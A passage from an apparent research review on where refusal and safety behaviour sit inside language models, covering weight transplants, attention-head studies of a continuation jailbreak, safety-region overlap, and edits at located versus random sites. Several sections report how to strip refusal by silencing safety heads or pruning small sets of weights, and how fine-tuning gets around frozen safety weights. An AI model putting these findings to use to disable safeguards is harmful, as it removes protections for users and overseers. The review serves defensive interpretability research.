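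The margins were tiny, however. In four of the searches, layers 8–11 led by a single prompt. In the other two they tied for first, once with four other groups and once with all seven, because no group had produced any refusals. The models also sampled their answers at random, so repeated tests can differ. For example, all three searches on the Qwen pair end with the same model, the one with every MLP block copied, but it refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless prompts in the three tests.

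In the 100-prompt check, layers 8–11 again came first, with 13 refusals, but layers 20–23 had 11. The results for half-networks fit the claim less well. In the Qwen pair, layers 8–11 are in the first half, but the second half produced at least as many refusals as the first on all three prompt sets, and 44 compared with 24 on the 100 prompts. Layers 8–11 are probably one of the better groups to copy, since they came first in six searches and a larger check. But they account for a small part of the refusal in these models, and several other groups do nearly as well.

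This study measured edit success at every candidate site, which the head and neuron studies did not, so it provides some evidence about the best site to edit. For the Qwen pair, copying layers 8–11 produced about 3 more refusals out of 30 than copying the average group on TwinPrompt and AdvBench, and less than 1 more on SGXSTest. The study tested only one kind of edit, on a model that had no comparable safety training. The result may not hold for a model that already refuses most harmful requests and needs help resisting a jailbreak.

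The transplants also transferred over-refusal. Zong and colleagues collected 100 harmless prompts that the aligned Qwen model refused. The other model refused 33 of them after receiving all the MLP weights, 2 after receiving the attention weights, and 1 after receiving only layers 8–11.

### Why adding a part can lower refusal

In the greedy searches, adding another aligned block often, surprisingly, moved the model further from the aligned one. The table shows refusals out of 30 as the number of copied groups grew.

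| Search | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen pair, TwinPrompt | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | – |
| Qwen pair, SGXSTest | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | – |
| Qwen pair, AdvBench | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | – |
| Llama pair, TwinPrompt | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama pair, SGXSTest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama pair, AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |

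Refusals fell at some point in five of the six searches. They also fell in the 100-prompt check, from 64 to 61, when the last group was added. Many of these drops are small enough to be noise. The fall from 24 to 19 is more convincing, partly because over-refusal rose at the same step, from 9 harmless prompts to 11.

The evidence that the groups interact is clearer. On TwinPrompt, copying the Llama pair's eight groups separately produced 3 refusals in total, while copying them together produced 21. On AdvBench the figures were 1 and 17. The Qwen pair showed the opposite pattern on AdvBench, with 47 refusals when the groups were copied separately and 27 when they were copied together, so several groups must have triggered refusal on the same prompts.

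To see what this does to localization scores, let v(S) be the number of refusals after copying a set of groups S. There are then two ways to value a group c:

value alone = v({c}) − v(∅)

value added to S = v(S ∪ {c}) − v(S)

The two are guaranteed to agree only if the effects of the groups are additive. They disagree for layers 20–23 of the Llama pair, and no single score for these layers could be right in these three cases. The layers produced no refusals on any prompt set when copied alone. They raised refusals from 12 to 21 when added last on TwinPrompt, but lowered them from 8 to 4 when added seventh on SGXSTest.

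Zong and colleagues did not test why this happens, but a threshold would explain part of it. Suppose a model refuses when some internal signal reaches 1, and each of three groups adds 0.4. One or two groups bring the signal to only 0.4 or 0.8, so the model still complies, but all three bring it to 1.2 and the model refuses. Each group would then score zero when tested alone, even though adding it to the other two makes the model refuse.

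The drops may instead occur because each aligned block adapted during training to what the other aligned blocks write to the residual stream. In a hybrid model, some of its input comes from unaligned blocks, which may cause the aligned block to write something that cancels the refusal signal.

Someone who wants to fix a jailbreak starts with a model whose blocks are all already aligned, so they need to know the effect of changing one component while the others stay as they are. Copying that component into an unaligned model measures a different effect, and the Llama results show that the two can differ widely. Silencing components one at a time does start from the aligned model, but it tests only whether each component is necessary for refusal.

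Scores for single components don't identify good combinations either. In the Qwen pair, copying just layers 8 and 10 gave 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, as many as copying all of layers 8–11. On SGXSTest, the same two layers gave none, although layer 8 alone had given 5. A greedy search accounts for some interactions but tries only 28 of the 127 possible combinations of seven groups. Trying all 127 would have been feasible and would have shown whether layers 8–11 are part of the best combinations.

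### Assigning one jailbreak to attention heads

All these studies looked for the parts behind successful refusals. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead studied failures to refuse, using a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text that has already begun. For each harmful request, they had one prompt that the model usually refuses and one that often gets an answer.

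They used path patching, a form of activation patching, to copy one head's activation at a time between runs on the two prompts, and scored each head by the effect on the output. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the heads with large effects were mostly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. The paper's formula for the score doesn't match its description of the procedure, so the follow-up experiments are better evidence than the scores.

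In those experiments, the researchers silenced each of the ten highest-scoring heads while the model answered jailbreak prompts. They called a head a "safety head" if silencing it raised the attack success rate, and a "continuation head" if silencing it lowered the rate. They then silenced or amplified three heads of each kind. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Change to three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
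|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Random heads silenced | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |
| Safety heads silenced | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Continuation heads silenced | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Continuation heads amplified fivefold | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |

Silencing the safety heads shows that they are necessary for some of the remaining refusals, though this partly repeats the test that defined them. Amplifying them is more informative because it is a new intervention and also a repair. It stopped far more attacks than silencing the continuation heads, which supposedly drive the jailbreak. The comparison isn't exact, since the two edits differ in type as well as location, but it suggests that editing a component that opposes a failure can work better than editing the component that causes it.

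Deng and colleagues also built a defence that strengthens the safety heads' influence on each token and subtracts that of the continuation heads. It cut attack success from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. With random heads, the same defence cut the rates only to 24% and 53%. For this jailbreak, editing the chosen heads therefore works much better than editing random ones. The researchers sorted only ten heads into the two groups, so better ones may exist. They report the defence's effects on general ability but not on over-refusal.

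The heads that Deng and colleagues call safety heads don't do the same job in every model. In Llama-2, silencing them cut the share of harmful requests that the model recognized as harmful from 89% to 52%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, silencing them didn't affect recognition, and the researchers conclude that the heads in that model control refusal itself. A repair designed around one model's heads might therefore have a different effect in another model.

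Zhou and colleagues had studied the same Llama-2 model and found their most important head in layer 2, far from the layers that stand out here. The difference may come from the method, since the two studies silenced heads in different ways. It could also arise if the parts that normally support refusal differ from those that determine whether this jailbreak succeeds.

### Attention heads or MLP blocks

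These studies appear to disagree about where refusal is located. Zhou and colleagues could destroy it by disturbing one attention head, but Zong and colleagues transferred very little of it when they copied every attention weight. Studies of activation space don't resolve the disagreement, because the directions they link to refusal (one according to Arditi and colleagues, several according to later work) are in the residual stream, which both attention and MLP blocks write to.

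The interventions measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement. Silencing a head tests whether the aligned model's refusals depend on it, while copying weights into the unaligned model tests whether safety training changed them in a way that produces refusal. If a head learned to pick out dangerous words before any safety training, silencing it could reduce refusals, but copying its weights could have little effect because the unaligned model already has that head.

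Zhou and colleagues put the unaligned base model's attention weights into Llama-2-7b-chat, and it stayed almost as safe as before. They also found that Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, which share a base model, have many of the attention heads most important for safety in common. Both results suggest that these heads came largely from the base model and that safety training taught other parts of the model to act on what the heads detect.

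That experiment produced nearly the same kind of hybrid as one of Zong and colleagues' transplants. An aligned model with unaligned attention weights differs from an unaligned model with aligned MLP weights only in smaller parts, such as the vectors that represent each token. In both studies, aligned MLP blocks combined with unaligned attention blocks could refuse many harmful requests.

The explanation doesn't fully account for the Llama pair's results on SGXSTest. The aligned model had refused all 30 prompts when the researchers selected them, but copying all the MLP weights produced only 4 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced none. Most of those refusals must need both kinds of weights together, or weights that neither transplant included.

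Some of the disagreement also comes from how researchers silence components. When Zhou and colleagues removed the output of heads chosen over a whole set of prompts, safety in Llama-2 hardly changed. Li and colleagues searched attention outputs and MLP neurons with the same method and found text safety neurons mainly in the MLP blocks of the middle layers. Heads look most important when researchers scramble their attention, which has no direct equivalent for an MLP neuron.

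No study has applied both tests to one pair of models. A researcher could copy the aligned model's MLP weights into the base version of Llama-2, then scramble the layer-2 head in the modified model. If refusal appeared after the first step and vanished after the second, the head and the MLP blocks would both be necessary parts of one mechanism. Researchers would still need to compare edits to the head with edits to the MLP blocks to learn which to change when a jailbreak succeeds.

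## Whether different data and methods find the same safety region

Studies of attention heads and MLP blocks use different interventions, so their disagreement about refusal is hard to interpret. A cleaner test keeps the model and method fixed and changes only the harmful prompts. If a model has a safety region, meaning a particular set of weights responsible for safe behaviour, the method should find the same weights when given different harmful prompts.

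In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li and colleagues call this requirement "convergent identifiability". They also require that changing the region changes how safe the model is and leaves its other abilities intact. Earlier work had tested these two requirements to some extent, but had not tested convergent identifiability.

### How four methods select a region

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, score single weights with two formulas from research on shrinking networks:

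SNIP(w) = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

Wanda(w) = |w| × ‖x‖

L is the model's loss on a refusal, −log p(refusal | harmful prompt), so SNIP estimates how much that loss would change if the weight were set to zero. ‖x‖ is the overall size of the activations that the weight multiplies during the refusal, so Wanda estimates how much the layer's output would change.

The researchers select the top q% of weights in each row of a matrix and can then discard any that are also in the top p% for ordinary instructions. When they skipped the second step, removing the top-scoring weights from Llama-2-7B-chat destroyed refusal but also cut average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 58% to about 35%. When they discarded the overlapping weights and used SNIP to choose which to remove, removing under 3% of the weights raised attack success to nearly 100% while accuracy stayed above 50%.

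In their SafeNeuron method, Zhao and colleagues define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix. They measure how much a layer's output changes when they set a neuron to zero, and keep the neurons whose effect exceeds a threshold on every harmful prompt in the dataset. Zeroing about 0.5% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat, selected this way, raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 87%. The rate was 6% when the same number of random neurons were zeroed.

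Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, look for a region in LoRA weights so that they can repair models that became less safe during fine-tuning. They first exaggerate the effect of safety training to get a reference model:

W_ref = W_safe + β(W_safe − W_start)

W_start and W_safe are the LoRA weights before and after training on safety preferences, and β is 0.9. The method reduces the result to lower-rank matrices, selects the largest 20% of the weights, and copies them into the fine-tuned model, mainly in the layers that have moved furthest from the reference.

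SafeLayer, from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, selects a run of adjacent middle layers in two stages. The first finds the layers where activations for harmful and harmless prompts begin to diverge. The second extends a run of layers one layer at a time, each time scaling the run's weights and counting refusals of 731 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as "How to kill a Python process?". The effect on refusals should be greatest when the run ends at the last safety layer, because adding more layers dilutes it.

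### Ten datasets for each method

Li and colleagues applied SNIP, Wanda, SafeNeuron and NLSR to ten datasets each: the one from the method's original paper and nine new samples from a public collection of harmful questions. Each dataset had 128 prompts for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. The overlap is the number of components found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one. The ranges in the table cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different values of q and p.

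| Method | Models | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without components used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2 (7B and 13B), Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Llama-2 (7B and 13B), Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Llama-3 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR | Qwen2.5 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
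| NLSR | Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Weight selection may not be the only cause of NLSR's low figure for Mistral. The method selects weights from LoRA matrices produced by safety training, so new data could change the matrices as well as which weights are selected.

For the last column, the researchers ran each method on ordinary instructions and removed the components it selected there from all ten safety regions. For SafeNeuron on Llama-2, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Removing components can't make the union larger, so SafeNeuron must also select at least 1 − 0.16/0.62 = 74% of the neurons common to all ten regions when it runs on ordinary instructions. The most repeatable part of the region is therefore mostly not specific to safety. Ordinary tasks may still not depend much on it. When Zhao and colleagues silenced their safety neurons in the same model, average accuracy on two ordinary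 benchmarks fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%.

Some of the disagreement comes from changing the data source, but even similar prompts from one source gave quite different regions. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3, adding the last of the nine new samples reduced the overlap, excluding ordinary-task neurons, by only 3.3%, while adding the original paper's dataset last reduced it by 23.7%, to 0.19. The overlap for the nine new samples alone must therefore have been about 0.25, although their prompts were nearly identical in average meaning.

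### How to read an overlap of 0.3

Adding another region can never increase the number of weights that all the regions share, or reduce the number that at least one contains, so the overlap can only fall or stay the same. It therefore needs a baseline for the same number of regions. Suppose each of ten random regions contains a fraction q of the weights. A given weight is in all ten with probability q¹⁰ and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, so

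chance overlap ≈ q¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)

The chance level of overlap is about 10⁻¹⁹ for q = 1% and about 10⁻⁷ for NLSR's 20%. An overlap of 0.3 is far above both, and even NLSR's overlap of 0.01 on Mistral is almost 90,000 times the chance level.

However, regions can easily overlap more than chance predicts. SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so a large weight tends to score highly whether or not the prompts concern safety. This may also be why Wanda's regions overlap more than SNIP's, since Wanda's other factor ignores the loss. Regions found from ordinary instructions are a stricter baseline than random ones, and the last column of the table shows how much of the agreement disappears when that baseline is taken into account.

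An overlap of 0.3 is also far below 1, the value a single fixed region would give. Of the weights that at least one dataset selects, 70% are missing from at least one region. But the regions can still share many of their weights. If all ten are the same size, the weights common to all of them make up 81% of each region if every other weight appears in just one region, and 32% if every other weight appears in nine.

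A fixed region could produce the same figure if the selection of weights were noisy. If each dataset selected each weight in a true region with probability 0.9, and no weights outside it, two of the resulting regions would have an expected overlap of about 0.82, but ten would have an expected overlap of only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The overlap alone can't distinguish this from a small stable core surrounded by weights that depend on the data. Li and colleagues mention a region with no precise boundary as one possible explanation.

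### One kind of harm at a time

The researchers also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, and tested whether datasets closer in meaning produced regions that overlapped more. For SNIP and Wanda, with five kinds of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime and human trafficking, the correlation between similarity and overlap was 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, with twelve kinds, the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.28.

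The SNIP and Wanda regions seem to depend partly on what the prompts are about. Some of the selected weights may process the topic and contribute little to refusal, or the model may use different weights to refuse different topics. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. They are also imprecise, because five datasets give only ten pairs. For SNIP on the smaller Llama-2 model, the correlations were not statistically significant.

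The safety neurons a method identifies also depend on the language used. Zhao and colleagues ran their method in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and typically less than 30% of the safety neurons they found in one language were also found in another.

### The missing boundary of the safety layers

SafeLayer's first stage replicated well. In all four models that Li and colleagues tested, activations for harmful and harmless prompts diverged at similar middle layers with every dataset. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same pattern. But this divergence is evidence only of readability, meaning that a model's activations differ between the two kinds of prompt.

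The second stage, which is meant to find the exact layers, did not replicate. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge. It agreed closely with a human rater, but they still couldn't reliably reproduce the published refusal counts or boundaries. They then repeated the search for the last safety layer with two new sets of harmless prompts. Refusals peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama-2, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama-3. In Phi-3, the new prompts gave no clear boundary.

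*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scaled one layer of Llama-3 at a time and found the 13th most sensitive. That layer is near one of the three peaks, but the test was different, and a single sensitive layer need not mark the end of a run of layers.

### Neurons chosen by probes

Some evidence suggests that safety regions are more stable. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on ten models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then selected the MLP neurons with unusually large probe weights. The regions found using two harmful datasets had an average overlap of 0.90.

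This result contradicts the others less than it seems to, because it compares two regions instead of ten. If each dataset independently missed the same share of a fixed region, a pairwise overlap of 0.90 would correspond to about 0.59 across ten, which is within the range for Wanda and SafeNeuron. The researchers also used the same harmless prompts both times, so anything distinctive about those prompts would push the probes towards the same neurons. Changing only the random seed of the probe training gave a lower overlap, 0.77, so part of the variation does not come from the prompts.

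Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on false answers in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They trained probes to predict whether the model Gemma 3 4B would answer questions wrongly. The training penalized the use of many neurons, so each probe kept only 4 to 10 of 348,160. When they retrained the probes on random resamples of one dataset, the average overlap between the neurons that pairs of probes kept ranged from 0.45 to 0.69.

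The differences were larger across three question sets. The neurons found using general trivia and biomedical questions had an overlap of 0.29, which is far above chance, but the biomedical questions and web searches had no neurons in common. No neuron was found with all three question sets, so the measure used for the safety regions would have been zero.

Yet the probes worked on each other's data. The probe trained on web searches predicted errors on biomedical questions with an AUC of 0.81, although it shared no neurons with the probe trained on those questions. This is probably because many neurons carry nearly the same signal. In the combined datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. A probe limited to a few neurons selects one from each such group more or less arbitrarily, and a small change in the data can change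 which one it selects.

The evidence that these neurons cause errors is weaker. Silencing nine of them lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The significance test compared the selected neurons with no intervention, not with the random ones.

### Different regions and successful edits

Li and colleagues compared regions without editing them, and they present their results as a test of consistency, not as evidence that the methods fail in use. Overlap measures how many weights two regions share, but different weights can have similar effects, as the correlated neurons suggest. Researchers have also produced refusal by training either of two sets of weight rows that have no rows in common. Agreement between regions would not guarantee that the methods work, since some rankings stay stable across datasets but fail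 causal tests.

Yi and colleagues found that they could repair a model's safety at different regions. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-3-8B on data with 5% harmful examples, then copied in weights from their reference model at regions chosen in different ways.

| Region repaired | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.6% |
| Random | 46.1% |
| Wanda | 31.4% |
| SNIP | 30.1% |
| NLSR | 20.4% |

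Accuracy on the fine-tuning task did not fall in any of these cases. In a related comparison, the regions from SNIP, Wanda and NLSR shared more than 60% of their weights within each layer. Random regions of that size would share about 30%, so the methods found related but clearly different weights. The shared weights may explain some of the success. The random repair also helped, perhaps because copying almost any weights from an especially safe model makes the damaged one safer.

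Coarser locations, such as groups of layers, may be more repeatable than individual weights. Yi and colleagues reduced harmful answers most by repairing layers 8–11, which also came first in Zong and colleagues' transplant searches. However, repairing those layers substantially reduced accuracy on a news-sorting task.

Unstable selection still limits prediction, because a weight's score can't reliably predict the effect of editing that weight if the score changes with the prompts while the effect stays the same. This matters less for whole regions, because one weight may be able to substitute for another.

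Whether methods find the same region matters more for protecting safety than for repairing it, because a repair needs only one place where an edit works, while freezing weights has to block every pathway around them. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the rest on harmless examples. Even with 67% of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 50 examples raised attack success to 85%, compared with 91% without freezing. They suggest that training creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

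## Edits at located sites compared with edits at random sites

An edit at a located site can succeed even if the localization didn't help, because the same edit may work at many sites. Suppose editing the located neurons raises refusal of harmful prompts from 40% to 80%. If the same edit to random neurons raises refusal to 78%, the localization contributed almost nothing, but if it raises refusal only to 45%, the localization contributed most of the gain.

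Researchers who have compared edits at located sites with edits at random sites have reached different conclusions, mostly because they used different kinds of edits and measured success differently.

### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

Wang and Veitch tested Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a method that makes a model more truthful by changing the outputs of a few attention heads. They used the model Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

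They ran the model on questions followed by true or false answers. For each of the 1,024 heads, they trained a probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart from the head's activations, and they kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, ITI finds the direction u from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. It then adds a fixed vector to the head's output o whenever the model writes a token:

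edited output = o + α × σ × u

Here σ is how much the activations normally vary along u, and α is a strength that the researcher sets.

Other language models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The researchers multiplied the two ratings, since a model can avoid every falsehood by never answering. They compared editing the 16 located heads with editing 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the located heads led to much higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

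This comparison favours the located heads, because the probes and the added vectors come from the same activations. A head with a poor probe tends to get a noisy direction, so ITI will probably do badly there even if a better edit would succeed. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced the fixed vector with one found by training:

edited output = o + (a · z) × b

Here z is the combined output of all the heads in the layer. Training sets a and b, raising the probability of true answers relative to false ones, up to a limit. The researchers confine the edit to certain heads by setting b to zero for all the others.

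With this optimized edit, the 16 located heads did about as well as full fine-tuning, which here means applying the same kind of training to every head. But the random sets that had done so badly with ITI were often just as good, so the match with full fine-tuning is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those 16 heads.

The researchers then trained 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. For five of them, training that head alone worked as well as full fine-tuning, and none of the five had a very accurate probe.

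### What the five heads show

The single-head result helps explain why the random sets did so well. If 5 in 24 heads can each produce the full effect when edited alone, a random set of 16 contains at least one of them about 98% of the time, since 1 − (19/24)¹⁶ ≈ 0.98. Sets of 16 are therefore too large to show much about which heads are good edit sites.

The other 19 single heads did not match full fine-tuning, so location still matters when the edit is confined to one head. It is less clear whether probes help find a good head. Only 16 of the 1,024 heads were in the located set, so a random sample of 24 would contain 0.4 of them on average. It is therefore unsurprising that none of the five successful heads had an accurate probe, even if accurate probes do indicate good sites. Training each of the 16 located heads alone would be a better test.

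The single-head edits were also only partly confined to one head. The paper's definition restricts b but not a, so an edit could read from all 32 heads in a layer and write through one.

One objection is that a strong enough edit can work at any site, so its success at random heads is not evidence against localization. Training can create a behaviour at a site that previously had no role in it, as ROME seems to do when it rewrites facts through dormant pathways. On this view, the experiment shows that a successful edit is limited evidence of localization, but it doesn't show whether the 16 heads have a special role in the unedited model.

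The located heads did have a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities the model assigned to ready-made answers, instead of looking at the answers it generated. They suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it generates, though they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence. They also argue that a site can't usefully be called "located" if editing it works no better than editing a random one. That standard is right for choosing where to edit but too strict for explaining how the unedited model works, because a component can have a special role without being the only place where training could change the outcome.

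The result with the simple edit is still a good reason for people who use ITI to choose heads by their probes, even if the advantage comes only from finding a cleaner direction.

### Installing refusal by zeroing rows

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage for located sites over random ones. Their edit sets whole rows of weight matrices to zero and involves no training. Each row produces one number in a matrix's output, so zeroing the row makes that number zero. LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 1.38 million such rows in its attention and MLP blocks.

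The researchers scored rows with two attribution methods, which divide credit for an output among a network's parts. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit backwards from the output, layer by layer. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over a series of steps from a zero baseline to the actual values.

To find rows related to refusal, they compared how strongly the model favours the first words of a refusal and of a compliant answer:

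margin = score of refusal openings − score of compliance openings

A typical refusal opens with "I must decline", and a typical compliant response opens with "Sure". A row with negative relevance to the margin pushes the model towards complying. But many such rows help the model answer any request, so the attribution contrasts harmful prompts with similar harmless ones.

row score = C(harmful) − C(harmless) − λ × L

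C is the row's percentile rank within its layer for pushing towards compliance, and L is its rank for importance to ordinary text. The λ term protects rows that the model needs to write ordinary text. The researchers then zeroed the rows with the highest scores.

The edit removes rows that work against refusal on harmful prompts, similar to how Deng and colleagues silenced "continuation heads". It doesn't strengthen any part of the model that produces refusal.

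For each kind of harmful prompt, the researchers used 64 pairs of prompts to score the rows and 500 other harmful prompts to test the edit. They tried 36 combinations of λ and the share of rows zeroed, and kept the one that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while the model still wrote fluently and refused no more than 10% of matched harmless prompts.

They also ran three layer-matched random controls for each kind of prompt. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that LLaMA-3.1-8B refused after edits to the rows selected with LRP, and the average share for the controls.

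| Kind of prompt | Rows zeroed | Refusal, chosen rows | Refusal, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Since the controls matched the number of rows in each layer, the difference must come from which rows the method chose within the layers. Picking the best of 36 settings somewhat inflates the results for the chosen rows, but neighbouring settings usually gave refusal rates within 10 to 20 percentage points of the best, and most of these gaps are far larger than that.

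### Damage in the control models

The gaps are still larger than the increase in refusals that the edit caused. The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts, and zeroing the chosen rows raised that by about 33 points. The other 21 points of the 54-point gap arose because zeroing random rows reduced refusals.

Random zeroing also damages a model more than zeroing the selected rows. The scores used to select rows include a term that protects ordinary writing, which random selection lacks. In a separate test on the same model, zeroing a random 2% of rows raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) to 32, compared with 13 for the rows chosen for hate prompts. After the random edit, the model could not solve any of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

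This problem is worst for the medical and legal prompts, where the edit zeroed 10% of the rows. In two smaller Llama models, zeroing a random 10% of rows raised perplexity from below 20 to more than 7,000. The control model in the medical comparison probably couldn't write any coherent answer, including a refusal, so the difference between 76.8% and 0.3% partly reflects whether each model could still write coherently.

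The results for 1% and 2% of rows are better evidence that the choice of rows matters. A stricter control would pick rows at random from those that are unimportant for ordinary text. This would separate the benefit of finding rows that counteract refusal from the benefit of avoiding rows that matter for ordinary text.

The advantage was also smaller on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful prompts. After edits for crime prompts, the model refused 86% of the related SORRY-Bench prompts with rows chosen by LRP, 76% with rows chosen by IG, and 84% with random rows. For hate prompts, the figures were 94%, 80% and 78%. SORRY-Bench has only 450 prompts across 45 categories, so small differences mean little, but random edits clearly did well. The main advantage of editing the chosen rows was that the model kept more of its other abilities. After the crime edit, GSM8K accuracy was 19% with LRP's rows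 and 1% with random rows.

### Many sets of rows that work

Eswar and colleagues also compared the top 1% of rows according to LRP and IG. For every kind of prompt in all four models, only 3% to 6% of the rows selected by either method were selected by both. Each method therefore shared 6% to 11% of its rows with the other, compared with about 1% by chance. Both methods still installed refusal. On hate prompts in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was 82% with LRP and 84% with IG.

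The researchers conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that zeroing any of many different sets of rows can produce it. They claim only that zeroing the chosen rows is sufficient, not that refusal depends on those rows or that no other set would work. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, LRP selected rows mainly in late layers and IG mainly in early ones.

IG produced more refusals than the other method in nine of ten comparisons on the two small Llama models, but on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method produced more in five of ten. A localization method that predicts good edit sites in one model may therefore be the worse choice in another.

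The researchers also report that refusal is concentrated in MLP blocks, but the concentration they found is modest. Two of the three MLP matrices contained 77.6% of LRP's top rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B, while a random selection would put about 67% of its rows there, because those matrices contain two thirds of all the rows.

### Stable rankings that fail

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong if different sets of rows can all work, and agreement doesn't show that a method is right. Before studying refusal, Eswar and colleagues scored rows for their importance to ordinary text, once with 8 text samples and once with 128, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They then zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important, which should do the model little harm if the method is good.

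| Method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The unedited model's perplexity was 10.6. Edits based on the two most stable rankings destroyed the model, while edits based on the less stable ones did far less damage. Wanda's scores depend heavily on the size of the weights, so its ranking can be almost perfectly repeatable but still a poor guide to which weights matter for the model's performance.

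Stability is weak evidence of causal validity, meaning whether changing the rows has the effect that their scores predict. But instability isn't a good sign in itself, since IG was more stable than LRP and did less damage. The ranking by average activation failed for refusal too. Zeroing its top rows lowered refusal of hate prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%.

### The cost of the refusal edits

The edited models rarely refused harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. LLaMA-3.1-8B, edited for crime prompts using LRP's rows, refused fewer than 1% of these harmless prompts. But on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless prompts that sound alarming, the edit raised its refusal rate from about 30% to 88%, nearly as high as its rate on actual crime prompts. The equivalent edit raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on the same test from 60% to 100%.

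The edits also reduced accuracy on math problems. LLaMA-3.1-8B's GSM8K accuracy fell from 51% to 29% after the hate edit, to 19% after the crime edit, and to 0% after the medical and legal edits, which zeroed 10% of the rows. The researchers describe the edited models as diagnostic tools that aren't fit for deployment.

The refusal scores may also be somewhat too high, because the row scores depend on the opening words of refusals and the classifier that judged the answers is sensitive to similar wording. A model that had only learned to start its answers like a refusal could do well on both.

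The study tested whether models refuse plainly worded harmful prompts, but it did not test jailbreaks. A jailbreak may change which rows make the model more likely to comply, so rows chosen using plain prompts may be the wrong ones to remove.

### Forgetting from the wrong place

Training edits again give different results. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen information while keeping the rest. They trained LLaMA3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, then tried to make each model forget a tenth of the answers.

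The researchers scored the MLP neurons with three localization methods and trained only the output weights of the top 10%, then did the same with random neurons for comparison. Because an edit can always remove more knowledge by damaging the model more, they compared the methods at the point where each model still had 95% of its original general performance. In LLaMA3.1-8B, random neurons scored −14.9 and the three localization methods scored between −16.0 and −16.8, where scores closer to zero mean better forgetting. Random neurons also did best in OLMo2-7B and on a second measure that covers the whole trade-off between forgetting and remembering.

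The localization methods may have failed to find the right neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew which neurons had been changed to learn the answers to be removed. They trained a model on the answers it should keep, picked 10% of the neurons at random, and then taught it the remaining answers by changing only those neurons' output weights. They could then compare unlearning in that known region with unlearning in another random 10%. This design also avoids the circularity of checking one attribution method against another, a problem that *LACUNA* (2026) describes.

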